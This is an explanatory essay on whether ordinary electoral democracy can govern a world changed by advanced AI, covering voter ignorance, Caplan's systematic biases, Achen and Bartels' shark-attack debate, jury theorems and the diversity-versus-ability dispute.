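# Whether ordinary democracy can govern a world transformed by advanced AI

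## What it would mean for democracy to be inadequate

In most rich countries, adults elect lawmakers from competing parties, and courts and appointed agencies apply the laws and restrain the lawmakers. Doubts that this is a good way to run anything difficult go back at least to Plato. They are more pressing now that these governments must deal with artificial intelligence (AI) that may soon outperform people at most mental work. Some writers look at how elected governments have handled housing, immigration and falling birth rates, and conclude that nobody should trust them with AI. Others reply that critics exaggerate those failures, that democracy did not cause them, or that any other system would do worse.

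"Ordinary democracy" here means government by universal suffrage, with elected legislatures, parties, courts and appointed agencies, roughly as rich democracies have it now. "Democracy" alone is broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry defines it as a method of making binding group decisions in which the participants are in some sense equals at an essential stage. That would cover a parliament chosen by lottery, or a country that settled everything by referendum. So a person can think ordinary democracy is failing and want more democracy as a result. In his talk *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023), for example, the security technologist Bruce Schneier takes it for granted that democracy is good, and argues that institutions from the eighteenth century implement it badly.

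"Advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, including research on AI itself. As of late 2026, AI has reached that level in some fields and is close in others. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reports that AI systems are now superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's internal models. In mid-2025, the big news had been that AI could match the best high-school students at a mathematics olympiad. Anthropic has also said that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, a statement quoted with some alarm in The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026).

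### Three different complaints

Critics of ordinary democracy often treat three different complaints as one. The complaints are better considered separately, because they have different causes and fixing one can make another worse.

The oldest complaint is that voters want the wrong things. It concerns voter competence, meaning how well voters know the facts and can judge which policies or leaders serve their aims. Plato argued that politicians must appeal to the untrained opinions of the many to win office, so half-formed ideas end up guiding the state. Modern versions rest on surveys and experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good deal of data shows that citizens of large democracies know and care little about politics, and there is evidence that they often reason towards conclusions that affirm their existing political identity. If this is the trouble, a government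 will govern badly because it does what voters ask.

A nearly opposite complaint is that voters want reasonable things and do not get them. The symptom is an opinion-policy gap, a lasting difference between what most voters say they want and what government does. Schneier attributes this gap to hacking, by which he means using loopholes in a system's rules to subvert their purpose. His examples include gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one side), the filibuster (which lets a minority of the US Senate hold up most bills) and attaching unrelated clauses to laws that must pass. In his account, the rich and powerful find the loopholes and then use their power to stop anyone from closing them.

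These two complaints are in tension. If voters want harmful things, an unresponsive government may protect them. If they want sensible things, taking power away from them will make matters worse. Holding both complaints consistently requires an account of how they connect, usually that inattentive voters leave special interests free to use the state for their own ends and spread the cost over everyone else. *Against Against Handover*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the resulting dilemma. Elected representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, but people who vote on laws directly may be ignorant or short of time. Alexander caricatures California's system of letting citizens vote on laws with an "End Homelessness Act" that gives one cent to ending homelessness and, hidden near the bottom, $10 billion to the group that wrote it. He adds that most such tricks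 fail, but only after a lot of effort.

The remaining complaint is that democracy is too slow. Voters and their representatives might all want the right policy, and the law could still arrive too late to matter. One reason is the number of veto points, stages at which a person or body can block a decision. Another is the incentives of officials. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues that bureaucracies work to minimise how much blame can fall on any individual, so that nobody in them is ever in a position to take a stand. His example in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) is an environmental review for a minor policy that took three years.

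Slowness is tolerable when mistakes are easy to undo. Much of the practical case for elections rests on error correction, the capacity to notice that a policy or government is failing and replace it peacefully, which happens only after the fact. Schneier makes the same point about law in general, arguing that legal systems could wait to react because one person could do only so much damage. Dangerous technologies break that assumption by increasing the damage one person can do. AI may both increase that damage and make it harder to react in time if, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) expects, AI systems come to act much faster than human regulators can respond.

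In practice, people mix these complaints. One commenter on Ngo's talk blamed bad government on "the voters first and foremost", and then on the inability of anyone in power to govern by normal legislation. These are the first and last complaints, and they need quite different remedies.

### Judging by results and judging by equal standing

Whether a system is adequate also depends on what it is for. One test is whether it produces better laws and fewer disasters than other systems would. Instrumentalism is the view that results like these are the only test. The philosopher Richard Arneson defends it by arguing that political power is power over other people, which only those people's interests or rights can justify, so the way a society distributes it should be judged only by the outcomes. On this view, people have a claim to good government, and to a vote only insofar as voting helps bring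 it about.

Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten takes the thought about as far as it will go. The state is a "service provider", dispensing things like public order and redistribution, and if robot legislators did this better than human ones it would be fine to automate them, as it would be to automate rubbish collection. (Whether anyone should ever make such a handover, giving AI systems the authority to make political decisions, became a public quarrel among the heads of AI companies in November 2026.)

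Instrumentalists can support democracy. John Stuart Mill argued that when everyone has a share of power, rulers have to take more people's interests into account, and some evidence supports him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, and attributed this to the incentives that newspapers and elections give politicians. But these arguments are empirical, so anyone who rests the case for democracy on them has to accept that different facts could overturn it.

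The other test is whether a system treats citizens as equals, whatever it delivers. Three philosophers give different reasons for thinking that this requires an equal say:

- Peter Singer starts from disagreement. People who insist on their own way of arranging a shared life are in effect each claiming to be dictator. The claims cannot all succeed, and equal votes are a compromise in which everyone gives up the same amount.
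- Thomas Christiano starts from bias. People understand their own interests poorly and other people's worse, so it is not enough for rulers to treat them equally in some way that only the rulers can verify. An equal say is a form of equality that everyone can see.
- Niko Kolodny starts from force. Political decisions direct the use of coercion, and people with more control over coercion than their neighbours have a higher social rank than their neighbours.

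A wise and kindly elite would fail on all three counts even if it governed superbly.

None of these arguments is conclusive. People can disagree about Singer's compromise itself, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on without end. A minority that loses every vote may see little value in its visibly equal say. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) accepts that equality gives us important reasons to prefer representative government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but finds no significant egalitarian reason to prefer elections to the main non-electoral alternatives. A body of citizens chosen by lot, for instance, gives everyone the same chance of a seat. Equal standing is therefore a serious objection to rule by experts or machines, but a much weaker reason to prefer ordinary democracy to other ways of sharing power.

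David Estlund combines the tests. A procedure must do better than a coin toss, and it must make the best decisions of any procedure that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rule by experts could then produce better decisions and still be illegitimate, because reasonable people could refuse it. Schneier takes a similar but less philosophical view ("Outcomes matter here, but so do mechanisms"). He worries that people who let an AI govern for them would forget how to run a democracy.

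The relative weight of the two tests probably depends on the stakes. A country might reasonably accept somewhat worse housing policy in order to govern itself. It is harder to justify accepting an error that kills most of the people who had an equal say. The results test therefore matters more for AI than for most political questions, even to people who care a great deal about equal standing.

### The argument in four steps

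The claim that ordinary democracy cannot be trusted with advanced AI is a claim about results. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Democracies fail at important problems.
2. Democracy is the cause.
3. Some alternative would do better.
4. The same causes would operate on AI.

Each of these can be false while the others are true, and few writers argue for all of them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), for example, compresses the case. It argues that democratic oversight does nothing to reverse the unequal effects of private economic power, so expecting democracy to check the power of AI and of the companies building it is "simply delusional". The premise is too strong, given what African Americans gained from the vote after 1965. The argument also doesn't support step 3. If no other system would restrain these companies either, democracy might be inadequate in the sense of falling short of the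 task and still be the best system available.

The *21st Century Civilization curriculum*, a reading course that Ngo released in October 2025, is a current and fairly sweeping statement of step 1. He drew it up with Samo Burja, who writes about why institutions succeed and decay. They claim that Western countries could once build large infrastructure quickly, keep crime in their cities low and run competent bureaucracies, but no longer can, despite better technology. Over eleven weeks, the readings move from Western culture and "civilizational decay" through the managerial state and the psychology of elites to technology and finally virtue. Ngo acknowledges that most of the readings are informal essays, and he doubts that they have enough depth to persuade someone who starts out in strong disagreement.

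Some of the evidence in Ngo's earlier talk is also shaky. He showed US government spending at around half of the economy. When a reader pointed out that another graph showed a very different figure, he replied that the difference between federal and total spending would explain only part of the gap. He has since marked the talk's statistic on the number of government employees as incorrect.

Readers of the curriculum raised two objections, both more serious than a quibble with step 1. One commenter called the claim of decline objectively false because Western countries differ so much. Cities in the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia and Croatia are among the safest in the world. The Nordic countries have efficient bureaucracies, while Italy and Portugal do not. Even in the United States, the complaint about crime is out of date, because Detroit, San Francisco, Chicago and Newark recently recorded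 their lowest murder rates since the 1950s and 1960s. The commenter's best example was railways: Spain has nearly 4,000 km of high-speed track, while the commenter called Britain's latest line a disaster. AOL's *Spain’s high-speed trains aren’t just efficient, they have transformed people’s lives* supports the comparison, giving about 4,000 km for Spain and 2,800 km for France, against 110 km for Britain. California High-Speed Rail Authority's *High-Speed Rail Around the World* (2026) lists the countries with trains that reach 300 km/h, most of which are democracies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and Italy.

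This is a problem for step 2. Spain and Britain both have universal suffrage, parties, courts and agencies, so those things cannot by themselves explain why one builds and the other does not. The decline story has a similar problem. Western countries already held elections for most of the period of competence that Ngo and Burja look back on, so if they governed well then and govern badly now, something other than elections must have changed. A critic of democracy could reply that it might make failure more probable without guaranteeing it, just as smoking causes cancer although many smokers never get it. That position is coherent, but supporting it would require comparing democracies with other systems, not just listing things that have gone wrong in Britain and America.

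The second objection was that Ngo and Burja had picked the wrong failures. The commenter wrote that ordinary people face bigger threats than slow construction, such as losing a job, being evicted or going broke over medical bills, and that these all involve exploitation by elites. Ngo answered that job loss and eviction would not be very frightening if labour and housing markets were healthy, and that overregulation and the inability to build make them unhealthy. He also said that much elite exploitation is oddly wasteful, citing the enormous sums American healthcare wastes without even enriching the elites.

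The commenter objected that fear of losing work and home runs through novels set in India in the 1980s, Turkey in the 1920s and England in the early 1800s, and that modern American regulation can hardly explain all of those. Novels are thin evidence, but the point also seems worth applying to step 2, since England in the early 1800s was nowhere near universal suffrage. It changes the remedy too, because if the underlying problem is that a few people have too much power over the rest, giving voters less say would make it worse. The commenter expected AI to amplify such differences in power and eventually lock them in.

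Some obstacles would face any government, democratic or not. The Irish Times attributes much of the difficulty of regulating AI to fierce competition between businesses and between the United States and China. China is part of this race even though it holds no competitive national elections.

For step 3, a critic needs an actual alternative to democracy. The columnist Sean Thomas claims in *The Spectator* that "the smartest autocracies are outperforming us". Even if they are, he is comparing the best autocracies with democracies as a whole. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, and a country that gave up elections could not ensure that it became one of the smart autocracies. Autocracy is certainly spreading, and the same paper finds that the level of democracy the average person enjoyed in 2024 was back where it was in 1985. But this trend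 is evidence about who wins power, and only slight evidence about how well they use it.

Rule by experts is an older idea. Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026) describes how the political scientist Robert Dahl considered it for nuclear weapons in 1985. The subject seemed ideal for expert rule because it was highly technical, left little room for mistakes, and was beyond what ordinary citizens could hope to master. Dahl still rejected what he called guardianship, because experts in physics or strategy have no special skill in moral and political judgement and cannot be assumed to be benevolent or disinterested. He also admitted that democracies had already handed these decisions to a small group of people, and that it was far from clear how they could take them back.

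Whether a government that has failed at several things will fail at the next depends on why it failed. Step 4 is easy to overlook because a record of failure can seem like enough evidence that more will follow. A town, for example, may block new homes partly because the people who would live in them are an excluded party, meaning people a decision affects who have no vote where it is made. Dangerous AI would harm a country's own voters, so this cause may be weaker for AI, at least inside one country. Other causes, such as concentrated lobbying or slow procedure, could apply to AI largely unchanged.

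Ngo is pessimistic about AI for a different reason. He thinks no existing tool of governance is powerful enough to govern it, so governments can only choose between stopping it and not stopping it. An autocracy would have the same problem as a democracy. He proposes using AI within the state to help govern, under checks and balances that both sides of politics could trust, and compares the task to writing a constitution.

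## The case that voters know too little to govern well

Critics who say voters want the wrong things have to explain why, since the same people manage jobs and households competently enough. The economist Anthony Downs gave an explanation in 1957, and most later critics have built on it. Learning about politics takes time and effort, and one vote almost never changes the result, so people who care only about their own interests have no reason to learn. Economists call this rational ignorance. On this account, voters neglect politics for much the same reason that they don't read terms and conditions, and not because they're stupid.

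### What an hour's study is worth

A single vote is very unlikely to decide a US presidential election. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated the chance for the 2008 election, using forecasts from a week before it. The estimate multiplied the chance that the voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that, if it was, the state's vote would be tied. The result was 1 in 60 million for the average American, and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter.

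Suppose the right president would make a voter personally $100,000 better off, which is far more than most people have at stake. With a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, a correct vote is worth $100,000 ÷ 60,000,000, or about a sixth of a cent. In New Mexico, one of the four states, it is worth one cent. If the voter values an hour at $20, an hour of study costs 12,000 times what the average vote is worth. To break even, the voter would need to gain about $1.2 billion from the right result. The hour is worth even less than the vote, because it makes no difference unless it changes how the person votes.

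All of this assumes that the voter is selfish. In a single-level election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The philosopher Toby Ord has a short proof of this, which assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has one peak. Gelman discussed it in his blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). A bigger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the election, but a deciding vote then benefits more people, and the two effects roughly cancel. If the better president were worth just $100 to each of 300 million Americans, a 1 in 60 million chance of choosing that president would be worth $500 to the country. An hour of study with a one in twenty chance of correcting a mistaken vote would then be worth $25 or more,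 slightly above its cost.

Rational ignorance explains why selfish voters know little about politics, but it is a poor explanation for public-spirited voters. Most voters seem to be public-spirited, at least in the sense that they support what they think is good for the country. Perhaps they are willing to vote for the public good, which requires little sacrifice, but less willing to spend their evenings studying politics.

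Whatever the cause, the ignorance is real. Defenders of voters reply that surveys exaggerate it by testing trivia, and some questions are open to that criticism. The 2024 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey whose questions appear in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), asked how many years a senator's term lasts (six). People can choose sensibly between two Senate candidates without knowing that. But the same survey asked which of several things the federal government spends least on, and mistakes about spending matter more. In his Cato Unbound essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan cites a survey in which 41% of Americans believed foreign aid was one of the two biggest items in the federal budget. Only 14% said so of Social Security, the state pension. Someone who believes foreign aid is that large will expect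 cutting it to achieve a great deal.

Short quizzes also measure political knowledge imprecisely. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* uses four quiz questions to estimate how strongly political knowledge affects people's sense of a duty to vote. The estimates vary with the statistical method, and the largest is about two and a half times the smallest. Precise claims about how knowledge affects voters therefore deserve less trust than the finding that many people know little about politics.

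There is some evidence that the missing knowledge matters. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) cites five studies in which less informed voters agreed less with the positions of the parties they supported. This suggests that the quizzes measure more than trivia.

### Whether the mistakes cancel out

Widespread ignorance might still do little harm. Suppose 99% of voters know nothing and choose at random between two candidates. In a large electorate, each candidate gets about half of those votes, or 49.5% of the total, and the informed 1% decide the election. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. Caplan (2007), in a longer paper also called *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, accepts the logic and says that if voters' mistakes really were random, more studies of their ignorance would be irrelevant.

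Even if uninformed votes cancel out, the miracle of aggregation may be overstated, because it takes the candidates as given. In the model in *The Division of Understanding* (2026), two candidates choose how much effort to put into improving policy, and voters who understand more respond more to improvements. Each candidate's effort, *e*, satisfies *e* × *c′(e)* = *B*/4, where *c′(e)* is the marginal cost of effort and *B* is the average voter's understanding. If the cost of effort rises with its square, an electorate in which 1% understand everything and 99% understand nothing gets a tenth of the effort that a fully informed one would. The informed voters can still pick the better candidate, but both candidates will be worse. This is only a model, but the paper cites a consistent finding by James Snyder and David Strömberg that where the local press covers representatives less, voters know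 less and representatives do less work for their constituents.

Caplan's own objection is that voters' mistakes are not random. His main evidence is the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, in which the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University put the same questions to 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates. *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* (2002) analyses 37 of those questions and finds that the two groups disagreed about most of them, usually in predictable directions. Caplan sorts the disagreements into four biases.

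| Bias | What Caplan means by it | Example from the survey | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-market | Failing to see how markets turn private greed to public benefit | High business profits hold the economy back | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| Anti-foreign | Underestimating the benefits of dealing with foreigners | Having too many immigrants holds it back | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| Make-work | Equating prosperity with employment instead of production | Technology that displaces workers holds it back | 1.26 | 0.27 |
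| Pessimistic | Thinking that the economy is bad and getting worse | Average family incomes over the past 20 years | 0.39 | 1.14 |

The numbers are average answers. In the first three rows, 0 means "not a reason" that the economy isn't doing better and 2 means "a major reason". In the last row, 0 means incomes fell behind the cost of living and 2 means they outpaced it.

Economists' views may also reflect their own biases and interests. They are unusually well paid and secure, and may mistake what suits them for what suits the country, or they may simply be right-wing. Caplan tested both explanations by estimating what ordinary Americans would believe if they had an economist's training but kept their own income, job security, party and ideology. He found that self-serving bias accounts for less than 20% of the gap between economists and the public. Controlling for ideology widened the gap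 slightly, because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat. With all his controls in place, including education, the gap was still statistically significant on 31 of the 37 questions. On immigration it shrank from about 1.0 to 0.7.

This is a good answer to the charge that economists are rich or conservative, but a weaker one to the charge that they share assumptions because they are economists, since controlling for income or party can't remove those assumptions. Caplan quotes one critic, Steven Kelman, who had watched economists agree with each other inside a government agency and was reminded of the Soviet politburo. Caplan replies that education in general moves people towards the economists' view on 19 questions and away from it on two, and that educated people probably think more clearly. But they might also have absorbed their teachers' outlook.

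How much economists' expertise counts also depends on the question. They probably know better than the public why petrol prices rise. But whether "top executives are paid too much" is partly a question about fairness, on which economists have no special authority. And their relaxed answer about technology and jobs was based on experience of machines that replaced some kinds of work, so it doesn't obviously apply to AI that can do most kinds.

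Caplan also has a theory of why the public goes wrong, which he calls rational irrationality. He points out that rational ignorance would lead people to say "I don't know", so it doesn't explain why they hold confident opinions on subjects they have barely studied, or get angry when somebody disagrees. He argues that some beliefs feel good, and that people indulge them more when being wrong does them less harm. People who underestimate the dangers of drinking can ruin their lives, but people who underestimate the benefits of immigration lose nothing by it, because their own vote won't change immigration policy. When millions of people indulge the same comforting belief, everyone is harmed, which Caplan compares to pollution.

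The survey shows that the public disagrees with economists in a consistent direction, but it doesn't test the theory's claim that people hold their beliefs because the beliefs are pleasant and being wrong does them little harm. Pessimism is hard to explain this way, since it is unclear what comfort anyone gets from thinking that their children will be poorer. A proper test would measure whether opinions improve when people have more to lose from being wrong.

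If Caplan is right about the mistakes, however, voters' good intentions make things worse. In his results, income had almost no effect on economic beliefs. Other things being equal, 44% of the poorest respondents and 42% of the richest thought that tax breaks for business were a major problem. Public-spirited voters who misunderstood the economy in the same way would all push for the same bad policy, whereas selfish ones would at least want different policies, and some would notice that they gained from the thing everyone else wanted to ban. Caplan acknowledges that nobody knows how much bad policy results, and that finding out would take much more research.

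### Group loyalty and shark attacks

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have a bleaker theory, in which more information would not fix the problem. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that most people choose a party because people like them support it, and then take their opinions from the party. Attentive voters are just better at learning what their party thinks. If they are right, this would undercut some of the evidence that knowledge helps, since informed voters may agree with their party only because they have copied its positions.

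Loyalty to a group can still be a sensible shortcut that replaces detailed knowledge. A Black voter in the American South in the late 1960s did not need to read party programmes to know which candidates wanted to keep segregation. The shortcut works as long as a party keeps serving the group, but it gives voters little warning when the party stops doing so.

Voters who know nothing about policy might still correct a government's errors by judging its results, but Achen and Bartels think voters do this badly too, because they punish leaders for bad luck. In their most famous example, sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916, and beach resorts reported vacancy rates of 75% in high season. That November, according to *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (Achen and Bartels 2018), President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the four shore counties was about three percentage points lower than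 his earlier results and the rest of the state would predict. Achen and Bartels took this as a clear case of "blind retrospection", because Wilson could not control sharks.

Fowler and Hall (2016) re-examined the evidence in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* They collected data on all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and estimated that an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. They then reran the New Jersey analysis in 396 ways, varying choices such as which counties counted as affected and whether to exclude one of the counties. The estimated drop in Wilson's vote share was smaller than the original in 91% of these versions and statistically insignificant in 74%.

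Fowler and Hall also found that Achen and Bartels, when comparing towns within Ocean County, had left out the beach town of Sea Side Park because they wrongly thought it had split in two. Putting it back cut the estimated effect in beach towns from 12.8 points to 5.6, and when Fowler and Hall extended the comparison to all four shore counties, the effect disappeared.

Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed shark attacks sway elections in general. These attacks mattered, they said, because they ruined a tourist season and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. They also defended their choices with some good local history. One of the alternative analyses treats Hudson County as part of the coast, but its waterfront was docks. The Democratic boss of Essex County had a grudge against Wilson, which made the 1912 vote there a poor baseline. Achen and Bartels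 also argued that Fowler and Hall's analysis of the towns misunderstood how people voted on the shore at the time, and that the effect returns once the data are corrected.

Their reply is weakest on the last of Fowler and Hall's tests. In 593 state-level results with no recent fatal shark attack, coastal and inland counties diverged by at least as much as New Jersey's did in 32% of cases. Achen and Bartels answered that coastal counties differ from inland ones for many familiar reasons, and that this doesn't show that sharks made no difference. That is true, but if coasts often go their own way without sharks, a three-point gap in 1916 is weak evidence that sharks caused it. (The 32% includes states such as Texas, where the coast may be more distinctive, so it could be too high for New Jersey. It would have to be many times too high to restore the original level of confidence.)

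Achen and Bartels have evidence for the larger claim besides the shark attacks. They also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, and found that voters punished the government for them most of the time, though by amounts that varied a lot. But Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched almost a century of Irish election results with sports results and concluded that the games didn't affect the vote. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returns to the New Jersey case and describes recent research on such events as contradictory.

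Even a solid effect would not prove that voters are irrational. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that events outside a leader's control change what voters can learn about the leader. A drought is not the president's fault, for example, but it may show how well the president handles one. Rational voters would then also vote differently after a disaster.

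### The right to a competent jury

The arguments so far concern results. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voter ignorance is also an injustice. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he describes three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts anyway. Another relies on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The last convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Brennan thinks that the state has no business enforcing any of these verdicts, even if the defendant happens to be guilty. He then extends the thought to elections:

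1. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously alter their prospects, by force, if the people deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable or decide in an incompetent or unreasonable way. This is the competence principle.
2. Juries fall under the principle because their verdicts are momentous and defendants cannot refuse them. A careless jury exposes the defendant to undue risk.
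3. Government decisions are also momentous and compulsory. Bad monetary policy combined with high trade barriers, for example, can turn a recession into a depression.
4. Voters choose the people who make these decisions, so they hold power over others, including children and foreign residents who have no vote.
5. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable.

Brennan concludes that universal suffrage, as democracies now practise it, is unjust. Like Arneson, he treats a vote as power over other people, which directly challenges the argument from equal standing. He answers Estlund's complaint that knowing more than other people doesn't make anyone their boss by saying he claims only that incompetent people shouldn't be in charge, not that experts should be.

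Step 4 is in some tension with Downs's argument. Ignorance is rational because one vote is so unlikely to change the result, but for the same reason each voter has very little power over anyone else. Brennan replies that a vote is still a share of authority, and that anyone who denies this must also say that taking a person's vote away would not disempower them. That seems right, but it is odd to feel wronged by one stranger who holds a sixty-millionth of the authority, so any injustice lies in what the electorate does as a whole.

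Step 5 is more vulnerable, because a voter can be competent without knowing much. Brennan himself describes Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister endorses some of them. That might be enough to make Sally a competent voter, and no exam could easily detect it. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* makes the related argument that voters could choose competently without much effort if all political parties were sound, whereas restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision. This argument is weaker where parties are less sound.

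Brennan also grants that reasonable people will never agree on where competence begins, so restricting the vote might be unjust too, though less so. But his jury analogy does not clearly favour restricting the vote. Courts choose potential jurors at random from the adult population and dismiss some for bias or incompetence, but they don't look for people who already understand the case. Unlike voters, jurors must then sit through the evidence and hear both sides, and they decide in a group of a dozen or so, where each of them can make a difference.

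## The case that democracy works without expert voters

A jury can be right more often than any of its members, and in principle an electorate can too. This is the oldest of several arguments that democracy can work well even if most voters know little. The others concern how elections correct mistakes, what politicians must do to stay in power, and how democracies have performed compared with other governments.

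### When a majority knows more than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first argument in 1785. Suppose three people are choosing between two options, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, more often than any of the three alone would be.

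Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to groups of any size. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 74% of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about 98%. But if each is right only 49% of the time, those figures fall to 26% and 2%. On the economic questions where Caplan thinks the public is systematically wrong, adding voters would therefore make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

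Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because voters read the same news and share many assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), these common causes usually make voters more likely to be wrong when others are wrong.

Suppose the news is accurate on 70% of questions and misleading on the other 30%. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right when the news is accurate and a 40% chance when it is misleading, so individual voters are right 54% of the time overall. A majority of 1,001 voters is right about 70% of the time, because it nearly always gets the misleading cases wrong. Adding another million voters would not help, because the electorate can't be more reliable than the information its members share. If voters' errors were independent,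 the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Still, 70% is a good deal better than an individual voter's 54%, so the theorem still gives some support to majority rule.

The theorem applies to experts too. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, raise this problem for people who want the public to decide which values AI systems should follow. The majority of a panel of 101 experts who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 98% of the time, the same as the majority of 10,001 ordinary voters who are each right 51% of the time. Experts' errors are correlated as well, though, because they read the same journals. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer. That is reasonable for a question like whether a tax will raise revenue, but people who want the public to choose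 an AI's values often want this because they doubt that anyone can know the correct ones.

### Whether diversity beats ability

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a more ambitious argument for the many over experts in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore 2012). She claims that a group's success at solving problems depends less on how able its members are than on how differently they think. Including more people brings in more ways of thinking, so she argues that democracy should make better decisions than any small elite.

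She illustrates her argument with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one dissenting juror starts a discussion that eventually persuades the others to acquit the defendant. She relies mainly on a theorem that the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published in 2004, which Page summarises as "diversity trumps ability".

A small example, simplified from one in Romaniega (2023), *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how the theorem works. Four policies, A to D, are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann can improve A to B and C to D, but she can't improve B. Ben is less able on average and can only improve B to C. If the country starts at A, Ann can get it only to B, and so could ten copies of her. If Ben joins her, he can move it from B to C, and she can then move it to D.

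This is a good reason to include Ben, but the theorem proves much less than its name suggests. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six problem solvers, and number 1 is the best.

1. Throw the die 50 times and put the corresponding solvers in a group. The group almost certainly contains all six solvers, and Hong and Page assume that all of them together always find the best answer.
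2. Throw the die 10,000 times and pick the best 50 solvers from the results. These will almost certainly be 50 copies of number 1.
3. Hong and Page assume that number 1 sometimes fails, and that 50 copies do no better than one. The first group therefore wins.

So the "diverse" group contains everybody, including the best solver, while the "able" group is one solver repeated 50 times. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs a further assumption that no two answers have the same value. She argues that the corrected theorem does little more than restate its premises. It gives an employer no reason to prefer 20 random applicants to the 20 best, because the 20 best are different people, not copies of one person. Romaniega changes the assumptions to remove the copies and allow disagreement, and proves the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. He doesn't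 claim that his theorem applies to society either.

Hong and Page also ran a computer experiment that does compare different solvers. They placed 2,000 random values in a ring and gave each solver three step lengths to use in searching for the highest. A team of ten solvers chosen at random did better than a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result, but when she built teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

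Landemore has since qualified her position. In a conference draft, *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) reviewed ten later studies of the model. They found that diverse groups usually did better when the problem was very unpredictable, while able groups tended to do better when it was more predictable. Some studies had everyone search at once and then adopt the best answer found, which Landemore and Sakai consider closer to real discussion. In that setup, a roughly even mix of experts and others did best on the more predictable problems. They also reject the charge that the theorem is trivial, arguing that all theorems follow from their premises and that this one still surprises people.

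That is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection that the theorem compares the wrong groups. The simulations are better evidence, though they use "unpredictable" in an extreme sense. In the original experiment, knowing the value of one option doesn't help predict the value of its neighbours, so there is nothing for an expert to understand, and politics is rarely that chaotic. The models also assume that everyone recognises a better answer on seeing it, which critics of voters deny. Landemore accepts that majority rule will amplify a prejudice that citizens share, but she thinks a free society with minimally sophisticated voters is unlikely to be both badly mistaken and uniform in its thinking.

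Even if Landemore is right, her argument only partly defends ordinary democracy. According to a review in The Nation (2026) of her recent work, she considers electoral politics oligarchic by design, because elections favour the kind of people who are likely to be rich. The benefits of diversity would better support choosing lawmakers by lot than electing them.

### Getting rid of a bad government

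In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that we ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can do only limited damage and people can remove them without bloodshed, instead of asking who should rule. The political scientist Adam Przeworski explains that the losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance to win. This error-correction argument demands much less of voters than Condorcet's does. As Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib point out in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, which they can do without knowing which policy is best.

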